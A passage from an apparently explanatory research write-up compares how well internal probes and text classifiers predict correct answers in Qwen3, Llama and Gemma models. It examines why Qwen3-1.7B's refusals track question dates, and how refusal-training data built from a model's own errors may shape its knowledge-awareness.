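The same signal was much weaker in Qwen3-1.7B, where the probe for correct answers beat the text classifier by 4.4 points on PopQA and 9.6 on TriviaQA. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and the probe's lead on PopQA was still only 5.8 points.

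Qwen3-1.7B's refusals seem to have depended mainly on the date in the question rather than the obscurity of the fact. Kazei gave it 153 questions about obscure facts from before its training data ended, such as who won a particular Oscar in 1968. It got 102 wrong and refused none. All 147 of its refusals in that test were on questions about more recent events, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year.

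Kazei suspects that Llama's clearer signals come from its training, in which Meta generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly. He found no similar stage in the published reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as saying that the model's training data included examples that encourage refusals. The important difference may be whether developers choose those examples based on the model's own errors. That would fit Kang and colleagues' experiment, in which refusals tracked familiarity only when the "I don't know" examples used in training had also tracked it.
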